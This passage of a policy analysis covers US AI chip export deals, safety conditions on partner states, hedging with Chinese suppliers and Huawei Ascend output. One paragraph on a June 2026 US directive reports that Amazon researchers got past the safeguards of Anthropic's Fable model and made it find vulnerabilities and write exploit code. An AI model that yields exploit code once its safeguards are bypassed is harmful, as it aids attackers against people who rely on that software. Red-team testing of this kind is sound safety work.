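- **Safety regulation.** Each state would hold frontier AI systems on its territory to common standards aimed at preventing global catastrophes. Developers would probably test models for dangerous capabilities before release, and governments would monitor the largest computing providers to find out who was training such models.
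- **Benefit-sharing.** The states that gain most from AI would help the others, for instance with subsidised access to models, computing capacity for inference, or cash.
- **Nonproliferation.** Members would use export controls and cybersecurity rules to keep high-risk AI from states outside the agreement. A member that broke the rules could lose access to frontier chips and models.

In the earlier inequality, benefit-sharing raises *A*, the value of the package, to offset *b*, the burden of regulation. Nonproliferation lowers *C*, because a state that stays out cannot buy the same chips from another member. O'Keefe believes the threat of exclusion is credible because the United States and its democratic allies account for more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain. He concedes that China may offer technological aid with fewer demands, so he concludes that the benefits would have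 to be ambitious.

The benefits offered to members would also have to be easy to withdraw. O'Keefe worries that a state could collect chips and model weights, then leave the agreement and keep them. Each delivery increases what the state would keep if it left. Access to a model that runs on the supplying member's servers avoids the problem, but governments that want control over their own AI will value it less.

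Belfield proposes reserving advanced chips for states with certified regulation. His model is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars members from exporting nuclear material to states that do not accept international safeguards. He notes that many steps in making an AI chip depend on one to three companies, whereas each controlled nuclear item has at least six manufacturers. States that regulate frontier AI would also have a motive to enforce the scheme, because they would not want to supply a "compute haven", a country that attracts developers with lax rules and so undercuts regulation elsewhere.

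Belfield would introduce the scheme in stages. Suppliers would first give each advanced chip an identity number and record its owners in a registry, which could begin with reports from just six companies. Random audits would come next, followed by security features on the chips, such as a location check. Members would withhold chips from states without certified safeguards only in the last stage. Most of the early work would therefore also support the existing controls on China, and governments could postpone the hardest decision.

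Belfield expects the scheme to cause resentment, as the nuclear treaty has, by dividing states that may have a technology from states that may not. He names the UAE and Saudi Arabia as large importers that might resent it. The scheme would also encourage smuggling and efforts to build rival chip industries, though he replies that existing export controls already do so and that self-sufficiency is years if not decades away. The countries that control the supply chain would also have to keep cooperating. If Japan or the Netherlands tired of the arrangement and relaxed its controls on chipmaking equipment, China's shortage could end much sooner.

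Both plans are more practical than they look because their heaviest duties fall on whoever trains frontier models, which takes a huge number of chips that China can hardly supply. A ministry with a small cluster could buy from Huawei instead, but it would have few duties or none. Washington would therefore ask the most of the buyers with the worst alternatives. However, both plans would miss a small operator who downloads a dangerous model and runs it.

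### Whether Washington ever asked

The known deals may lack safety terms simply because American negotiators never asked for them. In KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*, the White House says the UAE promised in May 2025 to invest in American data centres at least as large as its own and to keep American technology from being diverted. The White House did not mention a safety obligation in that account, and neither did the Commerce Department in the reasons Freifeld reported for the July 2026 licence exemption.

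Just Security, a website on law and national security, criticised the July decision for "asking for so little in return". It found no new Emirati security commitments and no visible concessions on relations with China or Russia, and suggested that the Trump family's financial ties to G42's royal owner may have contributed to the decision. The criticism concerns security and geopolitics, but it makes it more plausible that the decision also lacked safety conditions. Winter-Levy had predicted in December 2024 that the incoming administration would probably not use chips to spread safety norms, because many Republicans distrusted the international network of AI safety institutes that Biden had supported.

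If the United States never asked for safety terms, their absence is no evidence of whether the UAE would have accepted them. The full terms of the deals are not public, so the public record would look the same if the UAE had privately refused an American request.

One reply is that negotiators could press for only so much, partly because officials' time is limited, and they pressed for other things. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule*, recall that the Biden administration took months to help broker a deal between Microsoft and G42 and never reached a broader agreement with the UAE. Four departments can each object to a licence or add conditions to it. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy warn that if the government has to deal with dozens of countries at once, it could end up with poor bargains or a backlog that stops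 exports altogether.

This objection is stronger against tailor-made deals than against a standard clause. The Commerce Department could write one paragraph on incident reporting and put it in every large licence, but checking compliance would take far more people. In 2022 a former head of the export control bureau told ChinaTalk that the department had only two officials in China to inspect sites.

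Washington is also limited by how much the buyer will accept. Suppose the buyer will accept a total burden of 50 in return for the campus, and Washington uses 25 on investment pledges and 20 on loosening ties with China. A safety obligation with a burden of 10 no longer fits, though the buyer would have accepted it alone. By 2026 Washington also wanted Emirati help against Iran, and the licence exemption may have been partly a reward for it. On this account, American officials could have asked for safety terms but preferred to make other demands. If China had more chips to offer, the buyer would accept less in total and that choice would be harder, but a shortage of Chinese chips would not make safety a higher priority for Washington.

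### What the view predicts

If the view is right, buyers of large campuses should complain about new American terms and then accept them, while buyers of small clusters should bargain harder or leave. Qatar's acceptance of continuous monitoring and G42's earlier break with Chinese suppliers fit the prediction for large buyers, but both cases involve security or alignment against China rather than safety. If the view also holds for safety conditions, a state seeking a hundred thousand chips would haggle over the wording of a duty to report incidents or admit outside evaluators, but would still place the order.

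The view would be seriously weakened if such a state refused the duty and soon received a comparable amount of computing power from China. Large Chinese exports while Chinese developers were still short of chips would also be strong evidence against it, because they would show that Beijing was willing to put foreign influence ahead of its own developers' needs. The view would fail in a different way if the state refused and built a smaller campus. China's shortage would be as real as McGuire says, but it would not have persuaded the state to accept the duty.

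The view also depends on whether governments keep to safety conditions after signing. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf* points out that leverage may shift over the years it takes to carry out a deal. Dissatisfied Gulf states could freeze payments, return to Chinese suppliers or even try to seize the chips. China's chip shortage might therefore lead a government to accept evaluators to get its first shipment, but not prevent it from barring them after the last.

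## The view that partners hedge because American supply can be cut off

Buyers also have reason to doubt that Washington will keep its side of a deal. Once a government runs its hospitals or cyber defences on American technology, US officials can delay shipments of new chips or switch off a service even if that government has kept every promise. On the third view, states therefore buy some Chinese technology in case American supply is cut off. They would do so even if American terms were lenient, so dropping the safety conditions would not win back all of that business.

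Woodward and Rogoyski, researchers at the University of Surrey in England, make a detailed case for hedging. They focus mainly on cyber defence, and their central example is what happened to Anthropic's models in June 2026.

### The June 2026 directive

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both used the same underlying model. Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including smaller AI systems that blocked requests for help with cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work.

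Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes it as an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Anthropic now needed a licence to transfer either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The order took effect at once. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

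The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic later learned that Amazon researchers had got past Fable's safeguards and made it identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reports that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, including Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot AI. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reporting this, but if it is right, the order denied foreigners little that they could not get from a Chinese company.

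The department relied on one legal power that allows interim controls on emerging technologies and another meant to keep goods from military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using them against every foreign person regardless of country or purpose. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the government had not published the order. Other companies and governments therefore could not read its terms.

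On June 26 Commerce Secretary Lutnick let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos again, and Anthropic restored it to a set of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. He withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable went back online worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained a new safeguard that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic was still working with the government to restore foreign partners' access to Mythos.

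*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in return to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed. Anthropic separately promised to let government evaluators test its most powerful new models before release.

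Testing models and reporting misuse are close to the safety obligations that some researchers want from partner states. Washington had obtained both by withholding access, but from an American company rather than a partner state. Its legal argument was based on security, specifically the risk of diversion to foreign militaries. Foreign governments lost access to the models but had no part in the negotiations.

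### How foreign governments reacted

French President Emmanuel Macron raised the order at the G7 summit on June 17. According to Newsday (2026), he said it was a "good thing" that American officials recognised the dangers of frontier models, but called their response "strictly nationalist". He pleaded for access and promised more money for French AI in case cooperation broke down. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026) reported that he also discussed giving Europeans access through trusted partners.

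Other politicians were alarmed at how suddenly the models had disappeared. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) quotes British MP Al Carns, who said hospitals, companies and researchers had lost Fable without warning. Former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and the UK. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) says an American "kill switch" is no longer hypothetical.

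On the Monday after the order, the Chinese developer Knowledge Atlas, better known as Z.ai, released a new open-weight model and advertised it as an alternative to models that could suddenly disappear. Its shares rose more than 30% that day. *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) quotes the consultant Paul Triolo, who expected governments to explore French, Canadian and Chinese models. CEPA, a Washington think tank, wrote that European and Asian customers were already looking to "less erratic" suppliers.

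This is good evidence that partners were alarmed, but weak evidence that they were moving to China. The European politicians Nolan quotes wanted European capacity or a coalition of middle powers. Japan suggested that it might turn to OpenAI, which is also American and was soon limiting its own newest model to vetted partners at Washington's request. Chinese models were already popular because of their low prices. DeepSeek charged $3.48 for the same amount of output that cost $50 from Fable, so a customer who switched that summer may simply have wanted to save money.

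### Why a dependent state might insure itself

Woodward and Rogoyski draw on the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who coined the phrase "weaponized interdependence" in 2019. Farrell and Newman studied networks such as international bank messaging, in which most traffic passes through a few hubs. A state that controls a hub can cut others off (the "chokepoint effect") or watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect"). Woodward and Rogoyski see the June directive as an example of the chokepoint effect. They add that coercion gives its targets a reason to leave the network, and that repeating it makes them leave faster.

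Satellite navigation is the best precedent for this view. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and could still deny the service in a crisis after that. Europe built Galileo, China built BeiDou and Russia revived GLONASS, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Europe built its own system despite being an American ally, because it could not be sure of access to GPS. But Europeans did not give up GPS, and most phones now use several of these systems together.

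Malaysian ministers had been speaking in favour of two suppliers for a year before the directive. In May 2025 the home minister said Malaysia would not pick between the United States and China (Confino, 2025, *Malaysia will work with both the U.S. and China in developing AI*). That November the trade minister told The Sun (2025) that he wanted companies to have "controlled, competitive, and secure access" to both Nvidia's and Huawei's chips. At the opening of Huawei's first AI laboratory outside China, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim welcomed investment from East and West but said Malaysia would keep control of how its data is governed and how its public institutions use AI (Newswav, *Malaysia aims to build AI capabilities for global competition*).

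Anwar also worries about the US CLOUD Act, under which American courts can make American companies hand over data they store abroad. Kannan (2026), in *Malaysia Reportedly Eyeing Huawei Chips for RM2 Billion Sovereign AI Push*, names the protection of sensitive government and military data as the main reason for keeping Malaysia's national AI project at home. This is a fear of American surveillance more than of being cut off. Malaysia's case therefore supports the claim that states hedge whatever a particular deal contains, but gives weaker support to the claim that they hedge because they expect a cut-off. The difference matters for safety conditions because usage reports and outside evaluations would let Washington see more.

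A simple calculation shows when insurance against a cut-off is worth buying. Suppose a small Chinese system costs a ministry 1 unit a year in extra equipment and staff. If American supply stops overnight, the ministry loses 20 without this fallback and 8 with it. Six months' notice would give it time to find a replacement, so the losses fall to 7 and 4. The fallback is worth buying if the yearly chance of a cut-off, multiplied by the loss it prevents, is more than 1:

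| | Loss without fallback | Loss with fallback | Yearly chance above which the fallback pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden cut-off | 20 | 8 | About 8% |
| Cut-off with six months' notice | 7 | 4 | About 33% |

On this view, partners are hedging against a cut-off rather than the burden of the American conditions. Easing the conditions would therefore not remove the motive to hedge unless it also made a cut-off less likely.

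### What this means for safety conditions

Safety conditions can make a cut-off more likely. If Washington threatens to stop supply whenever a partner breaks a safety obligation, each new obligation adds another way to lose that supply. The risk is greater if American officials alone decide what counts as a breach.

The threat is also weaker once the ministry has hedged. To avoid a sudden cut-off, it would accept an obligation costing up to 20 without a fallback, but only up to 8 with one. If the yearly chance of a cut-off is 10%, a ministry that expects no notice will buy the fallback, while one that expects six months' notice will not. The second ministry will still accept an obligation costing up to 7, almost as much as the first. In this example, being able to act without warning gains Washington little and pushes the ministry to buy from China.

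Woodward and Rogoyski want supplying states to publish their criteria for restricting access. They advise dependent states to negotiate for advance consultation, exemptions for allies and remedies when access stops. A safety agreement could similarly define a reportable incident, give the partner time to correct a breach, allow appeals and make a delay to the partner's next order the first penalty. Partners would probably find such terms easier to accept than the June directive, even if they had more formal duties. Anthropic objected to the directive on similar grounds, agreeing that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a transparent process set out in law.

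Unpredictable enforcement would do the most damage to incident reporting. The June cut-off began when researchers found a flaw in a safeguard. A partner government that expected the same response would have a reason not to report the flaws it found.

A government that discovers someone is using a model to attack power grids cannot wait out a six-month notice period before restricting access. For such cases, Woodward and Rogoyski suggest keeping access open to allied cyber agencies and operators of critical infrastructure while restricting everyone else. A narrow emergency power would still worry partners, but less than an undefined one.

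### What a Chinese fallback cannot do

China can cut off supply too. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that Beijing could stop its companies from releasing future models, for example if attackers used a Chinese model against Chinese interests. A government could keep running the weights it had already downloaded, but they would gradually fall behind newer models. Washington may also restrict the use of Chinese models and chips. In July 2026 it was reportedly considering limits on access to Chinese open-weight models, and it has long warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break American law. An American ally might then depend on Washington's decisions for both its main supply and its backup.

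A fallback is also far smaller than the American compute it backs up. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for serving its Kimi K3 model, while a frontier cluster has around 100,000. The UK's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, and a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. A fallback of this size could keep essential services running but could not replace a large American campus.

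*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026), by Winter-Levy and two Carnegie colleagues, uses the term "frontier premium" for the gap between the best AI systems and cheap alternatives. The larger the gap, the more a country loses by relying on a fallback. If the gap is small, an open-weight model is a good fallback. If it is large and growing, they suggest hedging instead by controlling something the American AI industry needs. The Netherlands can attempt this without buying anything from China because it is home to ASML, which makes chipmaking equipment, but few other countries can.

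The June episode may also have been an aberration, since it lasted less than three weeks. Woodward and Rogoyski admit that they are generalising from a single case, but they expect governments to reuse a tool that has been shown to work. After the controls ended, Fortune (2026) observed that the United States was still running essentially a licensing regime for frontier models.

### A layered strategy

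Woodward and Rogoyski do not advise dependent states to train their own frontier models, which would cost billions of dollars and need constant reinvestment. They recommend several cheaper protections, and China has an obvious part in only two of them:

| Layer | What a government would do | Possible Chinese role |
|---|---|---|
| Access guarantees | Negotiate criteria, consultation and remedies with the supplying state | None needed |
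| National inference capacity | Run sensitive services in data centres it controls | Supplier of chips |
| Open-weight fallback | Store model weights locally and practise switching to them | Developer of the models |
| Pooled capacity | Share computing centres with other states | None needed |
| Talent | Train people to evaluate, adapt and operate models | None needed |
| Basic cyber security | Patch software, protect passwords and monitor networks | None needed |

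They estimate that national inference capacity costs tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, and that adapting an open model to a national language costs under ten million. They think a country with little money would almost certainly get more protection from spending it on basic cyber security than on training a model.

They also advise organisations to use at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different producing countries, and to keep an open-weight model as a fallback. By producing countries they mean the United States and China, so following this advice in full would require a Chinese supplier. A government could follow most of it by running a Chinese open-weight model on Nvidia chips in its own data centre. This would protect it from another order like the one in June, but it would still need American permission to buy more chips if the United States required a licence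 for exports to its country.

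## How many useful AI chips China can spare for export

The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia about 5.9 million. The gap in computing power is much wider. Huawei's chips will be equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4% of the 23 million H100-equivalents that Nvidia will make. Even at the high end of the uncertainty range, Huawei's total would be only 6% of Nvidia's.

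That percentage matters a great deal to the race between American and Chinese developers, but much less to a ministry abroad. The ministry needs Huawei to have a few thousand chips left after supplying its Chinese customers, and those chips must run the models the ministry wants.

### Huawei runs out of memory first

An AI chip combines logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, with high-bandwidth memory (HBM). China can make plenty of dies. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, calculates that Huawei could finish more than five million 910C chips in 2026 if it had enough HBM. With Chinese-made HBM alone, it expects 250,000 to 300,000.

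Manufacturers make HBM by thinning memory dies to a few hundredths of a millimetre, stacking eight or more of them, and connecting them with copper channels running vertically through the silicon. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American company Micron dominate the business. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is only starting to mass-produce HBM.

Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before the American controls of December 2024 took effect. Samsung delivered seven million of them in the final month, after Washington had announced the rule. A 910C uses eight stacks, so the stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up what remains of its share this year, and estimates 2026 production by adding up each source of memory:

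| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower Chinese memory, not HBM | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Foreign HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

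The last column is calculated using the conversion rates. Each version of the 950 counts as about half an H100, based on its rated speed in eight-bit calculations. The 910C cannot handle eight-bit numbers directly, so Epoch AI compares the two chips' speeds in sixteen-bit calculations. The published total implies that each 910C counts as about 0.8 of an H100.

Half of the chips therefore contain no HBM. The 950PR probably uses something close to the memory in phones and laptops, which CXMT makes in large volumes. The evidence is the chip's low memory speed and a purported photograph in which the memory sits too far from the logic dies to be HBM. The 910Cs, which provide almost 40% of the year's computing power, depend on foreign memory that Huawei cannot legally replace.

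The figure for smuggled memory is the least certain. Epoch AI treats unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors as smuggling and estimates the amount of memory by assuming a price of $15 a gigabyte, or $360 for a 24-gigabyte stack. That price was plausible in 2025, but *HBM smuggling* (Stan 2026) cites a Shenzhen broker as saying that a unit of HBM3E, a recent generation, had risen from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 within a year. At that price, the same revenue would buy less than a tenth as much memory. The total number of chips would hardly change, because smuggled memory goes into only 80,000 of the year's 1.5 million.

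### Why the estimates differ

The published figures for Huawei's output vary by a factor of four for 2025:

| Source | Chips in 2025 | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, for all of China | 200,000 | – |
| McGuire, middle estimate | 400,000 | 1 million |
| McGuire, high estimate | 800,000 | 2 million |
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | Under 1 million without more foreign HBM |
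| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million |

McGuire used the upper end of the public estimates as his middle case and doubled it for his high case, which he called very aggressive. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis instead based their estimate on the parts Huawei had. They combined its HBM stockpile with the more than 2.9 million Ascend dies they found TSMC had made before the US government cut off that supply. Their higher figure for 2025 is probably more accurate because it accounts for these foreign parts. Epoch AI reached almost the same number, but it relies partly on SemiAnalysis's data, so it doesn't independently confirm the figure.

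For 2026, the two teams largely agree on how many chips Chinese HBM can support. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis expected up to 300,000, and Epoch AI expects 240,000. Most of the remaining difference between their forecasts comes from the 950PR, which uses slower memory. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis dismissed such memory as unsuitable for leading language models or for serving them on a large scale. Huawei later designed the 950PR, its highest-volume chip of 2026, around it and limited the performance loss by using the chip for the part of the work that depends least on memory speed.

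Applying the same conversion rates to McGuire's estimates gives 650,000 to 1.3 million H100-equivalents for 2026, with Epoch's total in between. One per cent of Huawei's output would then be 6,500 to 13,000 H100-equivalents. Huawei could supply a government that wants a small cluster at either end of that range, so the disagreement matters mainly for large orders.

### Whether the shortage ends by 2028

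The investment research firm Bernstein made the best-known forecast of a Chinese surplus. Its *中国AI芯片大报告* ("Big report on China's AI chips") predicted that domestic suppliers' share of the Chinese market would grow from 17% in 2023 to 55% in 2027. From then on, it suggested, weak demand, rather than limited supply, might limit sales and push prices down. Aigazine, reporting Bernstein's figures secondhand, puts Chinese output at $39 billion in 2027 and $91 billion in 2028, when demand would be $88 billion.

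According to a forum post by gotodistance in *Chinese semiconductor thread II*, Bernstein expected Chinese companies to sell $82 billion worth of chips at home in 2028. That would leave $9 billion worth for export or storage. At $37,000 each, roughly what Huawei was asking for a 950DT in September 2026, this is about 240,000 chips, or 120,000 H100-equivalents. That would be enough for one fairly large data center campus abroad.

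The forecast's account of the bottleneck is weak. Bernstein thought die production and advanced packaging were probably holding China back in 2025, and expected a rapid expansion of 7-nanometre production to help. But if HBM is the real constraint, more dies will not produce more finished chips. Measuring output in dollars can also mislead during a memory shortage, because the value of production can rise while the number of chips stays the same.

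Bernstein also expected Nvidia's share of the Chinese market to fall to 8% in 2026, according to Nikkei Asia's *Moore Threads and peers bring China AI chip independence closer*. Such a fall would be poor evidence of a Chinese surplus, because export controls and Beijing's import policy can reduce American sales even while Chinese developers lack enough chips. TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* concluded that the gap between China's demand for computing power and its supply was still widening.

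Analysts disagree about how soon Chinese memory will catch up. Futurum's *Escape Velocity* agrees that HBM limits Ascend production, but it puts China only one product cycle behind and CXMT's shipments of an HBM3E equivalent in 2026. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) found in November that no Chinese manufacturer was yet making HBM in volume. Huawei has named its own memory technologies without revealing who makes them. It also plans to present an HBM design with twice the data-connection density of current Korean products, according to TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026). A better design would help only if a factory could make it cheaply and with few defects.

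Epoch AI is more pessimistic about 2028 than Bernstein. It uses a SemiAnalysis forecast that CXMT will increase its HBM production from 30,000 wafers started a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. Huawei would have to share that HBM with Cambricon, Alibaba and other Chinese chip designers. It would then make just under a million H100-equivalents in 2028 using only Chinese HBM, about as many as it makes now using HBM from all sources.

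The outlook for 2030 is much less certain. In an optimistic scenario, China's HBM production grows eighteenfold from the end of 2026 and Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in a year. That is less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028, but 14 to 20 times Huawei's present output. Such an increase could leave many chips for export even if China remained far behind.

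### What Chinese companies want to buy

For now, Chinese buyers would take every AI chip Huawei could make. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in a data centre in Inner Mongolia. That is half of the 950DTs Epoch estimates Huawei will make in 2026, though some of DeepSeek's chips may arrive later.

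Prices have risen accordingly. Reuters' *China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) reported in September that Huawei was asking more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for a 950DT, 20% to 50% more than two months earlier, depending on the contract. The Straits Times puts the increase at 60%. Reuters also reported smaller increases at Cambricon and two other Chinese chipmakers.

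The American rules of November 2026 will add to Chinese demand for domestic chips by restricting Chinese companies' use of Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to Chinese suppliers, according to AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips and may redirect up to half of its budget for buying and renting them. Half of that 30 billion would buy 60,000 950DTs at the September price. Tencent may give some of the money to Enflame, a chipmaker it backs, but it expects Huawei to remain its largest Chinese supplier.

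The same rules make it harder for Huawei's competitors to help. TSMC has suspended some advanced orders from Chinese designers, who will now compete with Huawei for production capacity at SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. Sources told AsiaOne that Chinese production could not keep up with demand, and that they expected total AI investment by Chinese cloud companies to slow. Lower spending would not necessarily mean the lack of demand that Bernstein predicted, because companies that cannot get chips also spend less.

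Stan, citing a report in The Information, says Huawei has told some customers to find their own HBM for its next flagship, the 960DT, which will mostly use Samsung and SK Hynix memory. The account relies heavily on anonymous dealers. If it is accurate, the 960DT would be awkward for a foreign ministry to buy, because the ministry could hardly supply smuggled memory itself and might worry about buying a chip that already contained it.

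### How an Ascend compares with an Nvidia chip

The 950DT does about half as much arithmetic per second as an H100, but its memory is slightly faster. The table gives rated specifications, with arithmetic in petaflops, or thousands of trillions of operations a second:

| | Nvidia H100 | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, 8-bit numbers | 2.0 | Not supported directly | 1 | 1 | 4.5 |
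| Arithmetic, 4-bit numbers | Not supported directly | Not supported directly | 2 | 2 | 13.5 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 80 | 128 | 128 | 96 or 144 | 288 |
| Memory speed (terabytes a second) | 3.35 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 4 | 8 |

Chips process shorter, less precise numbers faster, and many models can answer requests using four-bit numbers with little loss of quality. In that format, the B300, Nvidia's leading chip of 2025, is almost seven times as fast as either 950, though its memory is only twice as fast as the 950DT's.

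The smaller gap often matters more for inference. For the 70-gigabyte model described earlier, generating each word fragment takes 21 milliseconds on an H100, about 18 on a 950DT and 9 on a B300. Even the 950PR, at 44 milliseconds, could produce up to 23 fragments a second for a single user, faster than most people read. It would serve fewer users at once, but that may be enough for a ministry's internal assistant.

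Huawei intends the two versions of the 950 to work together. The 950PR processes the whole prompt in one pass, which takes a lot of arithmetic but relatively little reading from memory. The 950DT then writes the answer fragment by fragment, which needs fast memory. A foreign buyer who could get only 950PRs would also have to use them to write the answers, which they do badly.

The 950's rated arithmetic speed is also lower than that of Huawei's previous chip, the 910C. McGuire saw this as a possible sign of trouble in Chinese factories. Epoch AI points more specifically to the dies. TSMC made many of the 910C's dies, which measure about 665 square millimetres each, while the 950's dies have to come mostly from SMIC and measure about 400. Larger dies are more likely to contain a defect, and the share of good ones falls exponentially with area. If 70% of phone dies measuring 137 square millimetres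 work, then at the same density of defects only about 35% of the 400-square-millimetre dies and 18% of the 665-square-millimetre dies would work. These percentages are illustrative, but they show why Huawei might accept a slower chip in order to make more of them.

Actual performance also depends on software. McGuire notes that DeepSeek's researchers found a 910C performed 60% as well as an H100, although its rated speed is about 80% of the H100's. If all of Huawei's 2026 chips fell equally short of their rated speed, the 880,000 H100-equivalents would do the work of about 660,000.

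The shortfall could be worse for an inexperienced buyer. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis test in which the same Nvidia system produced almost five times as much output per chip with one software package for running models as with another. A large Chinese developer can ask Huawei to send engineers and rewrite slow routines itself, whereas a small foreign ministry would depend on whatever Huawei supplied. To make its chips easier to program, Huawei has published much of its CANN software and changed the 950's hardware to support the programming style of Nvidia's CUDA.

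### Why training suffers more than inference

All of these weaknesses matter more in training, because one slow chip or congested link holds up thousands of others. In inference, a fault in one small group of chips doesn't necessarily affect the rest.

Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by linking more of them. In its CloudMatrix 384 system, any of 384 chips can exchange data with any other at 0.4 terabytes a second. Nvidia's standard rack links 72 chips at 0.9 terabytes a second each, but the speed drops to about a ninth of that between racks. Huawei's new Atlas 950 SuperPoD connects 8,192 chips. At that size, distant chips must send data through shared links that may become congested. Epoch AI considers Huawei most competitive in large systems, but Huawei has not published the measurements needed to judge how well the SuperPoD works.

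Large systems also use up scarce chips. A single SuperPoD filled with 950DTs would use 2.6% of that chip's estimated 2026 production and provide only about 4,100 H100-equivalents. MERICS, a Berlin think tank that studies China, says linked systems in general increase the number of chips China must produce to meet domestic demand.

DeepSeek tried to train its planned R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei engineers, and it went back to Nvidia. In September 2026, The Straits Times reported that leading Chinese developers still mostly trained their models on Nvidia chips, but used more Chinese chips to run them.

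A foreign buyer would need about 63,000 Ascend 950DTs for the 10<sup>26</sup>-operation training run described earlier, compared with 32,000 H100s. If poor software and slow links halved the efficiency, it would need about 126,000. Even 63,000 is a fifth of the estimated 2026 production of 950DTs, far more than Beijing is likely to release during a shortage.

### What the chips cost

Epoch AI had no authoritative price for the 950DT, so it assumed $20,000, half the price of Nvidia's B300. At that price, the B300 offered 3.4 times as much four-bit arithmetic per dollar as the 950DT but the same memory bandwidth per dollar, so the 950DT looked like reasonable value for inference.

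The price Reuters reported in September removes most of that appeal. With the 950DT at $37,000, the B300 offers more than six times as much arithmetic and almost twice as much memory speed per dollar. The assumed price was probably too low even before the summer. Removing a 50% increase from the September price gives about $25,000, and removing the 60% increase reported elsewhere gives about $23,000. Expensive memory could account for much of the price. If Huawei had to buy the 950DT's four memory stacks at the broker's price of $4,000 each, they would cost $16,000.

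Huawei's other chips are cheaper:

| | Reported price | Memory speed per dollar (gigabytes a second) |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | $12,000 | 0.13 |
| Ascend 910C | $16,000 | 0.20 |
| Ascend 950DT | $37,000 | 0.11 |
| Nvidia B300 | $40,000 | 0.20 |

By this measure the older 910C is as good value as the B300, but the stockpile of memory for it is running out. The comparison is rough, since the Ascend prices are what Chinese customers pay and the B300 price is approximate and may be out of date. The chip prices also leave out the extra servers, cables and electricity that a buyer of weaker chips needs for the same amount of work.

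Beijing or Huawei could subsidise exports, though this would not increase the number of chips available. To match the B300's memory speed per dollar, Huawei would have to sell the 950DT for about $20,000, which is $17,000 below the domestic price. The discount on 2,000 chips would cost about $35 million, a small sum for a government that wants a foothold in a foreign market.

### A small order and a large one

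Huawei offered Egypt 2,008 Ascend chips in a 2026 tender. That equals about 1,000 H100s if each chip counts as half an H100, like the 950, or about 1,600 if the chips are as fast as the 910C.

One of the Gulf authorisations of November 2025 covered up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s. The processor in a GB300 is rated at about 5 petaflops with eight-bit numbers, slightly faster than the standard B300 and about 2.5 times as fast as an H100. The full 35,000 would equal about 88,000 H100s, or a tenth of the AI chip output Huawei will make in 2026, measured in H100-equivalents.

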